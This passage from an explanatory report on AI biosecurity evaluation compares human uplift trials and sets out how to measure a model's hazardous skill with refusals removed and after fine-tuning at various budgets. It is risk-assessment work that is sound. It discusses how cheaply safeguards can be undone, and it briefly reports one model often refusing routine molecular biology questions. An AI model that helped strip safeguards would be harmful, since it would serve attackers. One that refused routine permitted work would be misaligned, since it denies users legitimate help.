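Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance (P = 0.759). More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also finished that task about six days sooner. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate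 steps.

Safeguards probably explain little of this result. The models ran without safety classifiers, so no provider filter blocked the participants. Hong and colleagues don't describe removing the refusal training, so the models could still decline requests, but the experiments were unlikely to trigger refusals because the virus and bacteria were harmless and the cells had tested negative for human pathogens. Assembling DNA is a possible exception, because Claude Opus 4, one of the available models, often refused routine molecular biology questions in SecureBio's tests. But participants could switch to another company's model. The researchers kept the chat logs, and counting the refusals in them would show how often participants had to switch.

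The participants' difficulties point to other causes. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have been able to spot the mistakes. People with models requested their first materials sooner but requested the right ones no more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

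Hong and colleagues also surveyed subject experts and skilled forecasters, who expected 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them to complete the main tasks. Both forecasts were too high, so the respondents underestimated how difficult the work was. They also expected models to more than double the success rate, which did not happen.

The trial has weaknesses as evidence of safety. So few people succeeded that, at the observed success rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. They measure the effect with an uplift ratio:

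U = performance with the model / performance without it

They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the ratio for the main outcome is 5.2 / 6.6, or 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with a doubling but not with a fivefold increase, at least for these beginners and mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools or more practised users could change the result.

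Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, about fourfold, although their models still had safeguards. If safeguards were the main obstacle, we would expect the trial without provider filters to show the larger benefit. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants and measured success differently, but it suggests that laboratory work itself was the larger obstacle. The scores of 72 and 78 in the invented example are also test scores, and neither measures the share of people who could turn the model's answers into laboratory work.

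### Correcting the estimate

To correct the proxy's estimate, an assessor first needs a record of each model's safeguards and which ones were active during each test. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift ratio of new models from their public benchmark scores, so that researchers need human trials only for occasional checks or when a prediction looks worrying. If someone fitted such a prediction to these two studies of novices without noting that provider filters were on in one and off in the other, they would confuse the effect of the filters with that of the models' skill.

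Next, the assessor should test the same model with its safeguards on and off, on both benign and hazardous tasks. Suppose that removing refusals raises the invented model's general score from 80 to 84. The line then predicts a hazardous score of 77.2, and the error for a customer who gets past refusals is 5.2 points, compared with 2 points if only the hazardous tasks are retested.

Any version that still refuses questions needs a score range instead of a single score. If the invented model scored 49 while refusing 30% of the questions, and the tester counted refusals as wrong, its range would be 49 to 79. The scores of 72 and 78 both fall within that range, so testing the deployed version alone couldn't show how much skill the refusals were hiding.

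For a holder of the weights, the assessor should measure recovery at several budgets. *Open Technical Problems* argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a report that someone restored an ability means little without the cost. Tse and colleagues' types of actor suggest sensible steps, from a skilled developer with one machine to an organisation with resources like the developer's own. For the invented model, the results might look like this:

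| Spent on data and computing | Hazardous score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond removing refusals | 72 |
| $100 | 73 |
| $10,000 | 76 |
| $1 million | 78 |

With a threshold of 75, the model becomes a concern at a cost between $100 and $10,000, which a small group could afford. If the score had passed 75 only at $1 million, far fewer attackers could have afforded it.

Some of the gain from fine-tuning may be new skill. To separate it from recovery, the tester can give the same training to a similar model that never had the safeguard. If that model rises from 74 to 78, then about four points of the invented model's six-point gain are probably new skill and two are recovery. The training material must not contain the test questions, and the tester should run a general test alongside the hazardous one, as in a relearning test.

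These measurements go out of date, so Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever its training data, later training, tools or form of release changes. A change in the form of release can make an old estimate wrong even if the weights stay the same. They give the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released first to vetted security partners, then more widely through an online service, and finally as downloadable weights. An assessor would need a separate estimate for each stage, because the people with access could do different things with the model at each one.

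### Worst case or marginal risk?

A *worst-case* assessment measures the most that a capable attacker could get out of a model, which is 78 in the invented example. A *marginal-risk* assessment measures how much the model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools.

The main argument for assuming the worst case is that nobody can recall published weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that developers should openly release advanced models only when credible evidence shows they can control the risks. They add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Tse and colleagues hold that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning, but can judge a closed model as its provider runs it. *Open Technical Problems* calls for tests that tamper with open-weight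 models before release.

Zhang's thesis quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. On this view, an assessor who has to guess how risky a system is should choose a higher estimate over a lower one.

An assessor can mistakenly apply this caution twice. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower score on its released version than a closed model would, to allow for what attackers can add. An assessor who has measured the fine-tuned score of 78 has already made that allowance and should compare that score with the ordinary threshold.

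The case for assessing marginal risk is that a capable model changes little if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Reflection AI applied this reasoning to Beam and judged its marginal contribution to biological weapons risk immaterial. Wallace and colleagues estimated the worst case for gpt-oss and then compared it with existing models. Tse and colleagues also recommend doing both, with the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for models well behind them.

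The result of a marginal comparison depends heavily on how the assessor treats existing models. Suppose the best existing open-weight model scores 70 as released and 77 after the same specialist fine-tuning.

| Comparison | New model | Existing model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 49 | 70 | 21 lower |
| Only the new model fine-tuned | 78 | 70 | 8 higher |
| Both fine-tuned | 78 | 77 | 1 higher |

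For an attacker who plans to modify the weights, only the last row is a fair comparison. The first row makes a model with strong refusals look much safer than its rival, although such an attacker can remove the refusals.

Beam's human trial was closer to the first row. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory project involving a dangerous virus, ten using a pre-release version of Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI says the sample is too small for a statistically significant result and concludes that neither model offers novices material help.

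The comparison may also depend on refusals. Beam refused about 65% of *BioTIER*'s sensitive prompts, and Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Some of Beam's apparent advantage could disappear if someone removed its refusals, and Reflection AI reports no in-house biology results from a version without them. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it can't provide an uplift ratio for either model.

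The difficulty and cost of recovery are another argument against relying on the worst case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. The argument is weak for small models, since restoring the filtered skill of a protein model took less than $100 of computing.

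Scarce data may be a larger obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues argue for hazardous text. An attacker with good data, expertise and plenty of computing may also need the model least. This is a good reason not to treat the highest score at any budget as a measure of the help a typical attacker would get. But that reason is weaker if the attacker publishes the altered weights, because people without the data or expertise can then use them.

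The worst-case score is the better measure of what an open-weight model can do. Comparing the model with existing ones is more useful for deciding whether to release it, provided that the assessor modifies them all in the same way. For a closed service, the score after a realistic jailbreak is usually the more relevant worst case, because the provider can still add a filter or withdraw the model.

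Marginal comparisons also need an occasional check against an older model, because small increases from successive releases can add up. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review these cumulative trends and adjust their release thresholds.
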